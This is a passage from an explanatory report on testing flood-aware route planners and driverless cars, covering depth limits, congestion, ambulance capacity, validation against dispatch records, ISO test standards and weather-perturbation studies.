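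Developers could test models on simulated storms that go beyond the historical record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their altered forecast, Fiona followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. As in Norfolk, the reference data for such a test would come from a model, not from measurements.

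Translocation suggests that training street-flooding models on many cities at once could help, because a cloudburst without precedent in Norfolk may resemble one that Houston has already had. But a model can't learn about a particular blocked drain or broken pump from other cities' data, and none of the three street-level studies tested whether a model trained in one city works in another.

### From a wrong depth to a wrong route

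An error in depth matters to a route planner when it changes a road from open to closed or the reverse. Misjudging a three-metre flood by a metre changes nothing, while an error of 10 cm near a vehicle's limit can put it in danger. OpenSafe Mobility can allow for this with a safety margin. It treats a road as open if

w ≥ d + δ,

where w is the depth the vehicle can safely wade through, d the modelled depth and δ the margin. With the 50 cm wading depth that Panakkal and colleagues used for passenger cars, a margin equal to the average camera error during Harvey, 48 cm, would close every road with more than 2 cm of water. A high-water truck with a wading depth of 1.2 m could still use roads with up to 72 cm. The same forecast can be accurate enough for one vehicle and nearly useless for another.

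Wrongly closing a road also does harm, because drivers must detour. Safaei-Moghadam and colleagues suggest choosing a model that misses fewer floods if detours do little harm, and one with fewer false alarms if they do a lot. By a rough calculation from their results, for every 100 reported floods, the random forest catches 73 and gives about 219 warnings without a matching report, while XGBoost catches 69 and gives about 169. The random forest therefore catches four more floods but gives about 50 more apparent false alarms. If each miss sends one vehicle into a flood and each false alarm causes one detour, the random forest is the better choice when driving into a flood is more than about 12 times as harmful as a detour. Unreported floods would lower that figure, because some of the extra alarms would be correct.

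Small risks also add up along a route. Panakkal and colleagues give the example of closing any road with at least a 5% chance of being impassable. If a route includes ten roads just below that limit and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one is impassable is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In a real storm the risks are linked, because an error in the rainfall affects many roads at once, so the chance is between 5% and 40%. A planner should therefore estimate the risk of the whole route instead of approving each road separately.

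Finally, a flood model's error rate can be much higher on the roads a planner chooses than over all roads. If the model correctly closes most low-lying roads but misses one, that road may become the shortest route left. It may even look fast because other drivers have turned back. To measure the error rate on chosen roads, testers would have to run the planner through each withheld storm and check the roads it picked.

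## Flood routing models checked against ambulance records

During a flood, how late an ambulance arrives depends on which roads are under water, how long the detour is, how many other drivers take it, and whether an ambulance is free when the call comes in. An accurate flood map shows only the first of these. Most researchers calculate the detour but leave out traffic and ambulance availability. A few have compared their results with how long real ambulances took.

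### The overlay method

Researchers lay a map of flood depths over a road map. They remove road segments where the water is too deep to drive through and lower the speeds on those with shallower water. Then they compute the quickest remaining routes and report either the added travel time or the area that ambulances can still reach in time.

Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *Medical deserts induced by pluvial flood*, followed these steps for Mentougou New Town, a part of Beijing with 656 road segments and eight hospitals. They closed every segment under more than 50 cm of water. For the others, they calculated a travel time of

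T = L / (v × α),

where L is the length of the segment, v its normal speed and α the share of that speed left at a given depth. In less than 5 cm of water α is 0.9 to 1, and between 30 and 50 cm it is 0.1 to 0.3. The team then mapped everywhere within eight minutes of a hospital.

Studies close roads at very different water depths. *Integrating urban traffic models with coastal flood maps*, which covers the San Francisco Bay Area, closes any road under more than three inches (7.6 cm) of water. A street under 20 cm of water is closed in that study, but in the Mentougou study it stays open at 30 to 60% of normal speed. *Assessing transport resilience to heavy rainfall* (2026) sets the limit at 30 cm. In its simulated storm, 15.3% of road links had at least 1 cm of water, but at the peak only 0.8% had 30 cm or more, so the choice of limit can greatly change how many roads a model closes.

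Some findings depend less on the depth limit. In Mentougou, the area within eight minutes of a hospital shrank sharply once rainfall reached the 50-year level. The flooded area grew quickly under either limit between the 20-year and 50-year storms, by 74% for water deeper than 50 cm and by 62% for water deeper than 30 cm. Yang and colleagues checked their flood depths at three sites against a real flood in July 2023, but their data did not include ambulance journeys.

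### A small network worked by hand

In an invented town, three roads lead from an ambulance station to a patient. The first takes 2 minutes to an underpass and 3 more to the patient. The second takes 3 minutes to a bridge and 4 more to the patient, and the third takes 4 minutes to a hilltop and 5 more to the patient. On a dry day, the ambulance takes the underpass road and arrives in 5 minutes.

A storm then puts 60 cm of water in the underpass and 10 cm on the far side of the bridge. Under the Mentougou rules, the underpass closes. If α is 0.8 in 10 cm of water, the last stretch of the bridge road takes 4/0.8 = 5 minutes instead of 4. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard way to find a shortest path, always extends the quickest unfinished route first. It reaches the bridge after 3 minutes and the hilltop after 4, then compares 3 + 5 = 8 minutes via the bridge with 4 + 5 = 9 via the hilltop.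 The overlay method therefore recommends the bridge road and gives a delay of 3 minutes. The 8-minute trip just meets an eight-minute target.

But the drivers who normally use the underpass also need another way across town. Traffic engineers often estimate their effect with the formula

t = t₀ × (1 + 0.15 × (V/C)⁴),

where t₀ is the travel time on an empty road, V the number of vehicles per hour and C the road's capacity. Suppose both open roads can carry 1,000 vehicles an hour, and that the bridge road normally has 800 and the hill road 300. The underpass had 1,000. If 800 of its drivers switch to the bridge road and 200 to the hill road, the bridge road takes 8 × (1 + 0.15 × 1.6⁴), or 15.9 minutes, and the hill road 9.1.

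| Road | Dry day | Flood, empty roads | Flood, most drivers on the bridge road | Flood, drivers spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underpass | 5 min | closed | closed | closed |
| Bridge | 7 min | 8 min | 15.9 min | 10.1 min |
| Hill | 9 min | 9 min | 9.1 min | 10.1 min |

The recommended route is now nearly seven minutes slower than the alternative. About 180 extra vehicles an hour on the bridge road, far fewer than the 800 diverted drivers, would be enough to make it slower than the hill road, which takes 9.1 minutes.

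The last column shows what happens if every driver has perfect traffic information. Drivers would move to the hill road until neither road was quicker, with 1,150 vehicles an hour on the bridge road and 950 on the hill road. Both would take about 10.1 minutes, so the choice of road would no longer matter much. The overlay method would still underestimate the journey by two minutes and wrongly count the patient as within reach.

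He and colleagues also left congestion out of their Bristol study, arguing that this is reasonable for emergency vehicles because they can pass traffic signals. That helps at a junction, but on a narrow bridge with full lanes the other cars may have nowhere to go, and in a flood the verge may be under water too. In the invented town, sirens would have to remove about 86% of the congestion delay before the bridge road was as quick as the hill road.

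### How much traffic a flood diverts

Some people stay home when it floods. If half of the underpass drivers in the invented town stayed home and the rest spread out across the two open roads, each road would take about 9.2 minutes.

Praharaj, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating impacts of recurring flooding on roadway networks*, estimated the effect in Norfolk. They had full traffic counts from only 12 places, so they trained a model to estimate traffic on 7,736 road segments from phone location data, road features, rain and tides. On days when the city recorded flooding, total driving time fell by 3%. In flooded areas on weekday afternoons and evenings, driving time fell by 7% and distance by 12%, which implies that average speed fell by about 5%. Traffic dropped substantially on freeways but rose on principal arterials, the main roads below freeway level, which an ambulance might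 well take as a detour.

A routing model therefore needs to represent both the missing trips and the diverted ones. *Nonuniform and inequitable healthcare accessibility losses during flooding-amplified congestion across US cities* (2026) simulates traffic in rush-hour floods and reduces the speed and capacity of wet roads, but keeps the number of trips unchanged, which may exaggerate the jams. *A city-scale assessment of emergency response accessibility to vulnerable populations and facilities* (Yin, Yu and Liao, 2021) applies the overlay method to Shanghai under four traffic conditions. Assuming typical rush-hour speeds is better than assuming empty roads, but those speeds alone don't account for the drivers a flood pushes onto the remaining routes. Wassmer, Bryant and colleagues, in *Unveiling hidden risks in healthcare from flood-induced transportation disruption in Germany*, warn that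 existing planning models often overlook such rerouting.

### Predictions compared with real calls

Patel, Waters and colleagues (2012) have already checked modelled ambulance times against real trips in Calgary, Canada, in *A validation of ground ambulance pre-hospital times modeled using geographic information systems*. They did not do this for floods.

The conference paper *Predicting the Response Time of Emergency Medical Services during Urban Flooding* (2023) used the overlay method to predict how much ambulance response times would change in floods, and compared the predictions with the actual changes. The method captured the delays from closed roads and detours. It did poorly on congestion, surges in demand and the service's limited capacity, all of which had a significant effect on response times.

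A shortage of ambulances can delay patients more than flooded roads do. The average number of busy ambulances equals the number of calls per hour times the hours each call takes. Suppose a town has ten ambulances and normally receives six calls an hour, each taking one hour, so six ambulances are busy on average. If a flood raises this to eight calls an hour, each taking an hour and a quarter, all ten are busy (8 × 1.25 = 10). Because calls arrive unevenly, a queue forms and keeps growing for as long as the flood lasts. A patient might wait half an hour for an ambulance to become free, but the overlay method counts only the few extra minutes of driving.

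Chen, Qian and colleagues included demand in a simulation of Zhengzhou, China, and identified the shortage of ambulances as a major cause of delay (*Supply-demand mismatch causes substantial deterioration in prehospital emergency medical service under disasters*). Their finding agrees with the conference paper, but it comes from a simulation and isn't a second check against ambulance records.

Pan (2025), in the Georgia Tech doctoral dissertation *Modeling Urban Flood Risks for Resilient Infrastructure, Emergency Services, and Public Safety*, reports that response times rose by 25% on average during floods and up to tenfold in extreme cases. If every call normally takes 8 minutes, a 25% average increase could mean that every call takes 10 minutes, or that one call in 36 takes 80 minutes and the rest still take 8. A service could deal with the first case by adding a few vehicles, but the second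 suggests that a few places were cut off and needed a boat or a crew stationed there in advance.

Pan also compared leading methods for estimating delay with real ambulance data and found significant errors. Lower-income communities suffered more from the floods, and the methods underestimated their risk by a larger margin. This larger underestimate is more worrying for planning, because a service that places spare ambulances by predicted delay would send too few to those areas.

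A single correction for the whole city would not solve this. Suppose a model predicts a 2-minute delay in two districts, but the true delay is 3 minutes in the richer one and 5 in the poorer one. Doubling all predictions gets the average right, at 4 minutes, but still hides the difference between the districts. Developers would have to check the errors district by district, which requires data from many more ambulance calls made during floods. Worse drainage data, fewer alternative roads or fewer free ambulances could each explain the larger errors in poorer districts, and each would need a different remedy.

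Both abstracts describe the errors but don't give their size, the city or the number of calls. They are good evidence that the overlay method leaves out important causes of delay, but an ambulance service elsewhere can't use them to adjust its own predictions.

One of Pan's remedies is better information about traffic during the flood. *Bridging Flood Sensing and Traffic State Estimation for Roadside Flood Sensor Placement* describes a method of the same kind. It uses past traffic speeds and flood closures to choose sites for roadside sensors, adding one sensor at a time where it most reduces entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

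H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possible traffic state. If a road is equally likely to be jammed or clear, H is 1 bit. If a nearby sensor changes the odds to nine to one, H falls to 0.47. The chosen sensors did reduce uncertainty in the traffic model. Ambulances would gain only if the sensors resolved uncertainty on roads where the answer would change the route, so a site that is best by entropy may not be best for dispatchers.

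### Bristol: reachable areas without ambulance data

He et al. mapped how far ambulances could get from Bristol's emergency hospitals in two, four, six and eight minutes. They found that no single hospital's ambulances could reach all of the high-risk city centre within eight minutes. Parts of the north-west and places along the River Frome were also out of reach. Some of these areas are not especially prone to flooding, so ambulances may not reach them within eight minutes on dry days either.

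He and colleagues made the map by reducing each road's speed by the percentage chance that it would fail in a given year, so the map does not represent any particular flood. For example, if a road normally takes 5 minutes to drive and has a 10% chance of becoming impassable at some point in a year, its speed falls by 10% and the drive takes about 5.6 minutes on the map. In reality, an ambulance would take 5 minutes on most days and would have to go another way on the day of the flood. The method is useful for finding roads where protection would help most, but its travel times are not predictions of response times.

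The flow speeds are also approximate. Bristol's flood maps contained only depths, so the team estimated speed as v = √(gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the depth. For 30 cm of water, this gives 1.7 metres per second. He and colleagues acknowledge that the formula probably overestimates the flow on flat floodplains, which would make roads look more dangerous than they are. But their assumption that ambulances always travel at the speed limit makes journeys look too quick. Without ambulance records, there is no way to tell which of these opposing errors is larger.

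Smart Water Magazine reports modelling for England in which ambulances could reach 84% of the population within the official seven-minute target in normal conditions, 70% in a 30-year flood and 61% in a 100-year flood. These percentages are model estimates, calculated without measured ambulance response times.

### Sweden: observed delays on modelled routes

*Assessing and screening flood exposure risks for emergency response* uses more than 117,000 Swedish ambulance dispatches to suspected cardiac arrests. The researchers used an algorithm to estimate a likely route for each dispatch, then compared the routes with seven years of modelled flood risk. On the most exposed routes, modelled flood risk was present 17% of the time, or about 62 days a year.

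Unlike the Bristol study, this one includes measured delays. The researchers looked for trips where a flood risk coincided with a slower response than the local norm. On flood-exposed routes, the average delay was 82 seconds per kilometre above the municipal median, which would add almost seven minutes to a 5 km trip. The delays were most common in urban centres in western and central Sweden, such as Gothenburg and Karlstad.

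The 82 seconds should not be read as the average effect of a flood. The screening keeps only trips that were slower than normal, so their average delay is bound to be above zero. Suppose floods had no effect, and half of all trips happened to be 60 seconds per kilometre slower than the median and half 60 seconds faster. Keeping only the slow trips would give an apparent flood delay of 60 seconds per kilometre. A better estimate would compare every trip on a route during a flood, including the fast ones, with trips on the same route at the same time of day in dry weather.

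The assumed routes add another uncertainty. If a crew avoids a flooded street by driving 8 km in ten minutes, but the algorithm assumes the direct 5 km route, it calculates 120 seconds per kilometre instead of the actual 75. The patient did wait longer, but the calculation places the delay on a street the crew never used. The Swedish study is therefore better suited to finding places worth investigating than to predicting how long a flooded street takes to cross.

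### ReinforceRouting

The overlay method computes a new route whenever the map changes. In *A reinforcement learning-based routing algorithm for large street networks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead used reinforcement learning to train an evacuation planner, ReinforceRouting. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulation and learns which ones earn the most reward. At each junction, the planner can turn left, go straight or turn right. It receives 1 point for reaching its destination and a penalty for being near floodwater more than 9 cm deep.

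For a vehicle at distance d from the nearest such water, the flood term in the reward is

min(0, max(C, log₂(d/T))),

where T is a reference distance and C, a number between −1 and 0, is the largest penalty allowed. This formula has an awkward property. Even with C at −1, the penalty stops growing once the vehicle is at half the reference distance. If T is 600 m, a vehicle 300 m from the water loses as much as one standing in it. The planner also learned from example routes produced by another flood-routing algorithm, which may have taught it to avoid water more strictly than the reward did.

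Li and colleagues trained ReinforceRouting on maps of Houston with flood data from Hurricane Harvey. To imitate a spreading flood, they could add flooded points at randomly chosen low-lying junctions during a trip. They then compared ReinforceRouting with Dijkstra's algorithm on 16,000 sampled routes, scoring each route's safety by the average distance from its junctions to the nearest flooded point. ReinforceRouting generally stayed farther from the water, and Li and colleagues report that its routes did not pass through flooded points, while those from Dijkstra's algorithm sometimes did.

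Average distance from the water is a poor measure of a route's safety, because one flooded junction is enough to stop a car. A route with nine junctions 500 m from the water and one flooded junction averages 450 m, so it scores higher than a route that always stays 300 m away.

The comparison also seems to favor the new planner. Dijkstra's algorithm can't use a link that has been removed from the map, so if its routes crossed known floods, those closures weren't in its map. A stronger baseline would be the ordinary overlay method, recalculated each time a new flooded point appeared. Any advantage ReinforceRouting still had would then come from predicting where water would spread, rather than only from having data on existing floods.

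The simulation omits several things that matter in a real evacuation. The reward has no term for other traffic, and each vehicle plans alone, so thousands of evacuees could receive the same advice and jam the same road. Li and colleagues left out U-turns to keep the model simple, although turning back may be the only safe choice at a flooded dip. They later applied the system to New York with flood reports from residents, but they retrained it for that city, so this did not test whether a planner trained in Houston works elsewhere. They also do not describe withholding a whole storm from training.

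All of these tests took place in simulation. Li and colleagues write that their algorithm still needs testing in real floods and propose a field experiment with actual weather and road conditions.

*Disturbance-aware collaborative routing for concurrent emergency response* (2026) addresses some of the gaps that the 2023 conference paper identified. It presents a system that predicts how an incident will disrupt traffic, then assigns several emergency vehicles together, taking into account how urgent each call is and whether two vehicles would get in each other's way. In a traffic simulator, the system reduced average and maximum response times compared with other methods. However, the tests involved traffic incidents, not floods. The system also learned the effect of an incident by comparing simulated traffic with and without it under the same demand, but demand changes in a flood because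 many drivers change their plans.

### What ambulance records leave out

The longest delays may be missing from the records. Suppose 100 people call during a flood and ambulances reach 90 of them in ten minutes on average, but never reach the other ten. Those ten calls have no arrival time, so the recorded average is ten minutes, only 25% above the normal eight minutes. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the share of all callers reached within a given time and counting unreached callers as failures.

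Even that leaves out people who never called, perhaps because their phones were dead or because they reached hospital in a neighbour's truck or a rescue boat. If most of them lived on flooded streets, the calls come disproportionately from places that were easier to reach, which makes the service look better than it was.

Response time usually runs from the call to the crew's arrival, so it includes both the wait for a free ambulance and the drive. A model that ignores the wait can still match the total by overestimating the driving time. Separate times for the call, dispatch and departure would reveal this error. NIAS, Northern Ireland's ambulance service, confirmed that floods can affect its own premises as well as slow its responses and force crews to find alternative routes. A model that starts every trip from an undamaged station would leave out the effect on premises.

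Crews and dispatchers also use knowledge that may never be recorded. During Hurricane Harvey, people in Houston, including emergency responders, worked out road conditions by hand from sources such as traffic alerts and cameras, according to Rice University's *Rice engineers develop AI system for real-time sensing of flooded roads*. If a driver turns around at a flooded dip and tries another street, the ambulance record may show only a late arrival. A GPS trace would show the turn, but not necessarily the reason.

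Even complete traces record only how long the crew's own route took, while testing a router requires the time for the route it would have recommended. Researchers can compare predicted and actual times when the two routes match. Otherwise, they have to estimate how long the recommended route would have taken, perhaps from other vehicles on those roads. If everyone avoided a street because it was deep under water, there will be no recorded times for it, and researchers may not notice that the router was wrong to recommend it.

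No published study appears to have tested an AI routing system live during a flood. A live trial with responders would provide some of the missing evidence.

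## Simulated and closed-course tests of extreme weather

An ambulance service can't wait for every road it uses to flood, and it can't send crews into deep water to test its planner. Testers can instead simulate floods in software or create them with real water on a closed course. They still have to decide which floods to include. If they copy the trips in last year's logs, they won't test any conditions missing from those logs.

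### Starting from the harm

Carmakers have the same problem with driverless cars. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association argues in its *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) that longer test drives don't guarantee coverage of all the conditions that matter, and that databases of past traffic and crashes are limited by what was recorded. Public recordings also consist mostly of images and vehicle paths, which often don't show why a sensor misread the scene.

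The association bases its tests on physics. It divides driving into perception, decision and operation (control of the vehicle), and asks what could disturb each of them. A test has to specify an effect of rain, such as a weaker sensor signal or less tyre grip, rather than just "rain". For a flood, a test could specify mirror-like water that hides the lane markings (perception), drivers ahead who stop or turn round (decision), or a car that starts to float (operation).

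This scheme omits route choice because the association treats it as a separate, strategic task. It also omits dangers that are likely but have not yet occurred, such as a load that may fall off a vehicle ahead. The association lets each company decide how far its cars should anticipate these. A cloudburst forecast over a low underpass is a similar danger, and a route planner can help most at that stage, before the rain falls.

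Testers of the hypothetical ambulance planner can work backwards from three harms to their possible causes: an ambulance drives into water it cannot cross, it reaches the patient but cannot get back, or it never comes because the planner treated a passable road as closed. For example, an ambulance might enter deep water because the map showed the wrong depth, the water rose after the crew left, or a closure notice never reached them. The testers then write a test for each cause, even if it has never occurred in the city.

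### How ISO 21448 and ISO 34502 organise the work

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers systems that can cause harm even when nothing in them has broken. It calls a weakness that can lead to such harm a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. In San Antonio, the functional insufficiency was a failure to stop, and the triggering condition was water on a high-speed road.

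Under the standard, developers describe what the system should do, identify hazards and set criteria for how much risk may remain. They look for weaknesses and triggering conditions, and change the system where necessary. Then they test the system in known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and keep monitoring for incidents after release. The standard covers weather, maps and any back-office communication that affects a vehicle's decisions. A planner that only advises a human crew fits the standard less well, because the standard applies to functions of production road vehicles.

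ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), or ISO 34502, adds a more detailed testing procedure. Developers first state what the tests have to show. They then define the range of relevant situations and look for risk factors, meaning conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. From these they derive specific tests, assign each one to a simulator, a test track or a real road, run them and judge the results. An ambulance service can borrow these steps for city streets, but the standard was written only for limited-access highways.

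This procedure ignores most details of the system, such as the limits of a particular image classifier, so that developers can reuse the scenarios for other products. ISO 34502 therefore recommends a second analysis that starts from the system, which can find faults that developers could not infer from any description of the weather. For example, many route planners handle a closed road by adding a large penalty to its travel time instead of removing it from the map. If every road is closed, such a planner still returns the route with the lowest total time, including penalties.

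### Depth, flow and speed of onset

A planner can easily pass a test with two metres of water in the underpass and still fail at 55 cm. Suppose the city applies the Australian limits for large four-wheel drives to its ambulances, which are 50 cm of still water and a depth times speed of 0.6 square metres per second. If its depth data is typically wrong by 10 cm, the most informative tests are at roughly 40, 45, 55 and 60 cm, where an error of that size can change whether the planner treats the underpass as passable.

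Tests need to vary the speed of the water separately from its depth. When water 40 cm deep moves at 1.2 metres per second, depth multiplied by speed is 0.48 square metres per second, which is within the limit. At 1.8 metres per second, the product is 0.72, which is over the limit. A planner that ignores flow will treat both cases the same and get one of them wrong.

The speed of onset determines how much harm old information can do. If the water rises at a rate r and the planner's latest reading has age L, the reading is too low by

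r × L.

When a river is rising 1 cm a minute, a water-level reading that is ten minutes old is 10 cm too low. In a cloudburst that raises the water by 5 cm a minute, it is 50 cm too low, enough to make an impassable road look dry. Testers who test only slow floods will conclude that ten-minute updates are good enough.

### Several failures at once

A storm can also damage the planner's sources of information. A power cut may stop the road sensors and the mobile network together, just as a late warning leaves more crews in danger. Suppose a stale map, lost communications and a late warning each affect 5% of flood trips. If they were independent, all three would coincide on about one flood trip in 8,000, which would look too rare to test. If the same power cut causes all three, they could coincide on one flood trip in 20.

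The number of cases grows quickly when testers try every combination of conditions. Five depths, three flow speeds, three speeds of onset and three failures that are either present or absent give 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 360 cases. About 15 well-chosen cases are enough to include every pair of settings at least once, for example 55 cm of water with a stale map. But this smaller set can miss dangerous combinations of three settings, so testers should add those that a single storm could plausibly cause.

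### Pass criteria and a test matrix

Testers should write down the pass criteria before they run any tests. Otherwise, a team whose planner sends an ambulance through water slightly over the depth limit, at 52 cm for example, will be tempted to pass it anyway. ISO 34502 makes setting the criteria the first step and describes two common forms, a maximum rate of dangerous behaviour or a reference driver whose performance the system must match.

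An earlier version of the Japanese carmakers' guidelines, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver 3.0* (2022), models such a driver. After recognising a danger, the driver takes 0.75 seconds to start braking and another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking, at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. The association used this model for hazards such as cars cutting in, but it can also be applied to water. From 40 mph, the driver would stop in about 40 m on a dry road, or 59 m on a wet road where braking reaches only 4 metres per second squared. A car that detects impassable water 60 m ahead should therefore stop before reaching it. If the water becomes visible only 45 m ahead on the wet road, even the careful driver would enter it at about 23 mph, so a fair criterion would be that the car enters no faster than this.

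A route planner needs different criteria. The table below uses the invented town with three roads from the ambulance station to the patient: an underpass (5 minutes when dry), a bridge (7 minutes) and a hill road (9 minutes). The ambulance reaches the underpass two minutes after leaving the station. Any road the table doesn't mention is open and dry.

| Case | Conditions | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
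| Shallow water, no alternative | 30 cm of still water in the underpass; bridge and hill road closed | Sends the ambulance through the underpass |
| Just over the depth limit | 55 cm of still water in the underpass | Chooses the bridge |
| Shallower but fast | 40 cm in the underpass, flowing at 1.8 m/s | Chooses the bridge |
| Sudden onset | 20 cm in the underpass at dispatch, rising 20 cm a minute | Chooses the bridge at dispatch |
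| Stale map | Map shows a dry underpass, but the reading is 30 minutes old and a cloudburst has begun | Treats the underpass as unknown and chooses the bridge |
| Late warning | Closure of the underpass arrives one minute after departure | Gives the crew a new route within 10 seconds |
| Three failures together | Stale map; the crew loses contact on leaving; the closure arrives after that | Chose the bridge at dispatch and gave the crew the hill road as a stored backup |
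| No way back | All roads open on the way out; forecast leaves only the hill road open 20 minutes later | Warns the dispatcher before departure and plans the return over the hill |
| Every route closed | At least 60 cm of water on all three roads | Offers no route, tells the dispatcher so within 10 seconds, and keeps checking for a road that reopens |

The first case is meant to catch a planner that rejects every flooded road, because such a planner would pass most of the other cases. Without that case, developers could improve their results by making the planner more cautious, and patients would wait longer.

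The last case shows a flaw in the penalty method. If the planner adds 1,000 minutes for each closed road, its totals are 1,005, 1,007 and 1,009 minutes, and it recommends the underpass, which is closed. The dispatcher may see only the recommended route. A clear "no route" is much more useful, because the dispatcher can ask for a boat or a high-water truck while there is still time.

Testers can run each case many times with small changes in depth, timing and traffic. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure put the failure rate for that case below about 1%, at least in the floods the simulator generates.

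### Three ways to produce the weather

A planner that only chooses routes takes in water depths, road closures and travel times, so testers can feed it numbers from a flood model without creating images of rain. To test a robotaxi, they have to reproduce a flood's effects on its cameras, lidar and tyres.

In a rendered simulation, software draws the street and calculates what each sensor would record. The car's decisions change what happens next, so testers can see whether it brakes in time. They can also set the water to any depth without endangering anyone. But developers have to model each part of the flood. CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, can cover a road with rain and puddles, but its weather settings change only the appearance of the scene, so tyres still grip as if the road were dry. Driving well in these conditions therefore shows only that the car can cope with how a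 wet road looks.

Testers can also alter data from real sensors. The street, the traffic and the camera's flaws are then genuine, and only the weather is artificial. For lidar, a simple version deletes points at random. A point at distance d survives with probability

e^(−αd),

where α sets the strength of the weather. With α at 0.01 per metre, 61% of points survive at 50 m and 37% at 100 m. This is a reasonable imitation of fog or rain in the air. It is a poor one for a flood, in which the missing points are concentrated where the water lies. An altered recording also can't show what happens after the car makes a different decision, because the recorded car has already driven on.

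On a closed course, the water and the loss of grip are real. Testers can fill a basin to a measured depth, repeat the approach at several speeds and stop the car with a barrier if it fails to brake. They could build two basins that look identical in muddy water, one 10 cm deep and the other 60 cm. A car that relies only on its cameras should stop at both, while a car with a working depth gauge feed should cross the shallow one. But a basin cannot reproduce a flooded district, and each depth takes time to prepare, so closed courses are best for checking a few cases near the limit and measuring the simulator's error. Waymo also uses a closed course for its winter work.

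### Searching for failures automatically

A test matrix covers only a few of the many possible trips, and search software can look for failures among the rest. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a program that starts from simulated trips without a collision. It uses positions, speeds and steering angles to find moments when another road user nearly crossed the car's path. It then replays the six or ten seconds around the riskiest moments with a small change, such as a different model of car or a different steering angle for the nearest vehicle.

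The researchers tested Foresee on two driving systems in CARLA. With ten-second clips and up to four risky moments per trip, Foresee found 122 collisions on average. Choosing the moments at random found 53, and choosing them with a program that looks for unusual camera images found 88. For one of the driving systems, they also replayed the trips around every second, which found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours. Foresee found 94 in 6.4 hours, or 40% of the collisions in about a tenth of the time. Foresee therefore finds problems quickly, but a search that finds none is weak evidence of safety, because Foresee missed more than half of the collisions found by replaying every second.

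Naziri and Stocco also replayed clips in heavy cloud, fog and rain, without changing the other road users. They recorded 46 collisions in 776 tests, all on trips that had no collisions in good weather. In 34 cases the car and another vehicle collided side-on, and in eight the car hit a pedestrian. The systems drove more slowly and avoided frontal collisions, but the researchers think slow driving caused some of the four rear-end ones. They don't report replaying the same clips in clear weather, so restarting the trips midway may explain some of the collisions.

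Foresee searches over the behaviour of other road users and leaves the weather as the tester set it. A flood version would need a different kind of near miss, such as the ambulance planner sending a crew through 45 cm of water three minutes before the road becomes impassable. The program could then raise the water by 10 cm or delay the crew by five minutes and run the trip again. Such a search would show that a failure is possible, but testers would need importance sampling to estimate how often it would occur.

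### A real car with altered sensors

Most studies of artificial weather are done entirely on computers. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (July 2026), Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco reported altering a real car's sensor data while it drove. The car, a Volkswagen Passat, drove at 20 km/h along a 450 m public street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked its lane.

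The researchers tested two systems: a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering commands, and a system that detected obstacles with lidar and planned a path around them. They collected 72 alterations, including noise, blur, snow, fog and missing lidar points, from earlier work. They applied these first to recordings, then to data replayed on the car's own computers, and finally to live data on the road.

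Some of the most detailed weather models were too slow to use. The lidar software had 200 milliseconds for each scan, but one detailed simulation of snow took about 35 seconds. The team replaced several such models with simpler ones like the formula above.

In a separate test in real conditions, the researchers compared two versions of the camera network. They had trained the original on about 292,000 images from 150 drives along the same street. They fine-tuned the other on those images plus a copy of each, altered by a perturbation of randomly chosen type and strength. Each version drove the whole street three times in each condition.

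| Condition | Original: runs finished | Fine-tuned: runs finished | Closest effect in the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Unaltered images |
| Wet ground | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | None |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Artificial splatter |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Artificial sun glare |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Artificial raindrops |

Both versions would have scored perfectly in a trial in nominal conditions. On wet ground, however, one of the original version's runs ended 42% of the way along the route when it left the road, and another ended at 62% in a collision. In mud, it never got further than 60%.

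### Did the fine-tuned network generalise?

Across the four harder conditions, the fine-tuned version finished 12 of 12 runs, while the original finished 1 of 12. This gap is very unlikely to be luck, so fine-tuning clearly helped on this street. It is harder to tell how well the network would handle an effect it had never seen.

The network had trained on artificial versions of roughly the same mud, glare and raindrop effects. Its success with these effects shows that crude imitations can prepare a network for the real thing. This is useful because imitations are easy to produce, as Lambertenghi and colleagues also point out, but developers can only imitate effects they have thought of.

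Wet ground is the better test of generalisation because the perturbations included rain in the air and changes in brightness and contrast, but nothing that made the road surface shine. The fine-tuned version still finished all three runs, while the other version finished one. With so few runs, this difference could be due to chance. If both versions were equally good and four of the six runs succeeded, the fine-tuned version would have three of the four successes one time in five. Three runs without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%, by the same 95% standard as before.

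The researchers trained and tested both versions on the same street, although in different seasons and with different parked cars. A stronger test would use a new street and a network trained without the effect being tested. For example, developers could train without splatter and test in mud, then train without glare and test in low sun. This is similar to testing flood models on whole storms withheld from their training data.

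Even a clear success on wet ground would be little evidence of how the car would handle a flood. The car needed the same steering on the damp street as on the dry one, but at a flooded street it would need to stop or turn back.

### How far simulated weather differs from real weather

The Passat experiments provide two measured comparisons, the first between altered recordings and live driving. The researchers ranked the perturbations twice, by the error they caused on recordings and by how often the car failed on the road. The correlation between the rankings, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship, was 0.56 for the camera network's steering error and 0.40 for the share of objects that the lidar system lost. None of the five camera tests with the largest error on recordings was among the five with the highest failure rate on the road.

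On recordings with simplified lidar rain, the system still detected 91% of the objects it had found in clear data, but the car failed on the road at all three strengths of this rain. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that detected vehicles briefly disappeared and reappeared during the live runs, and they suspect that this kept the planner from settling on a path. An average over a recording hides such gaps because most of the frames are fine.

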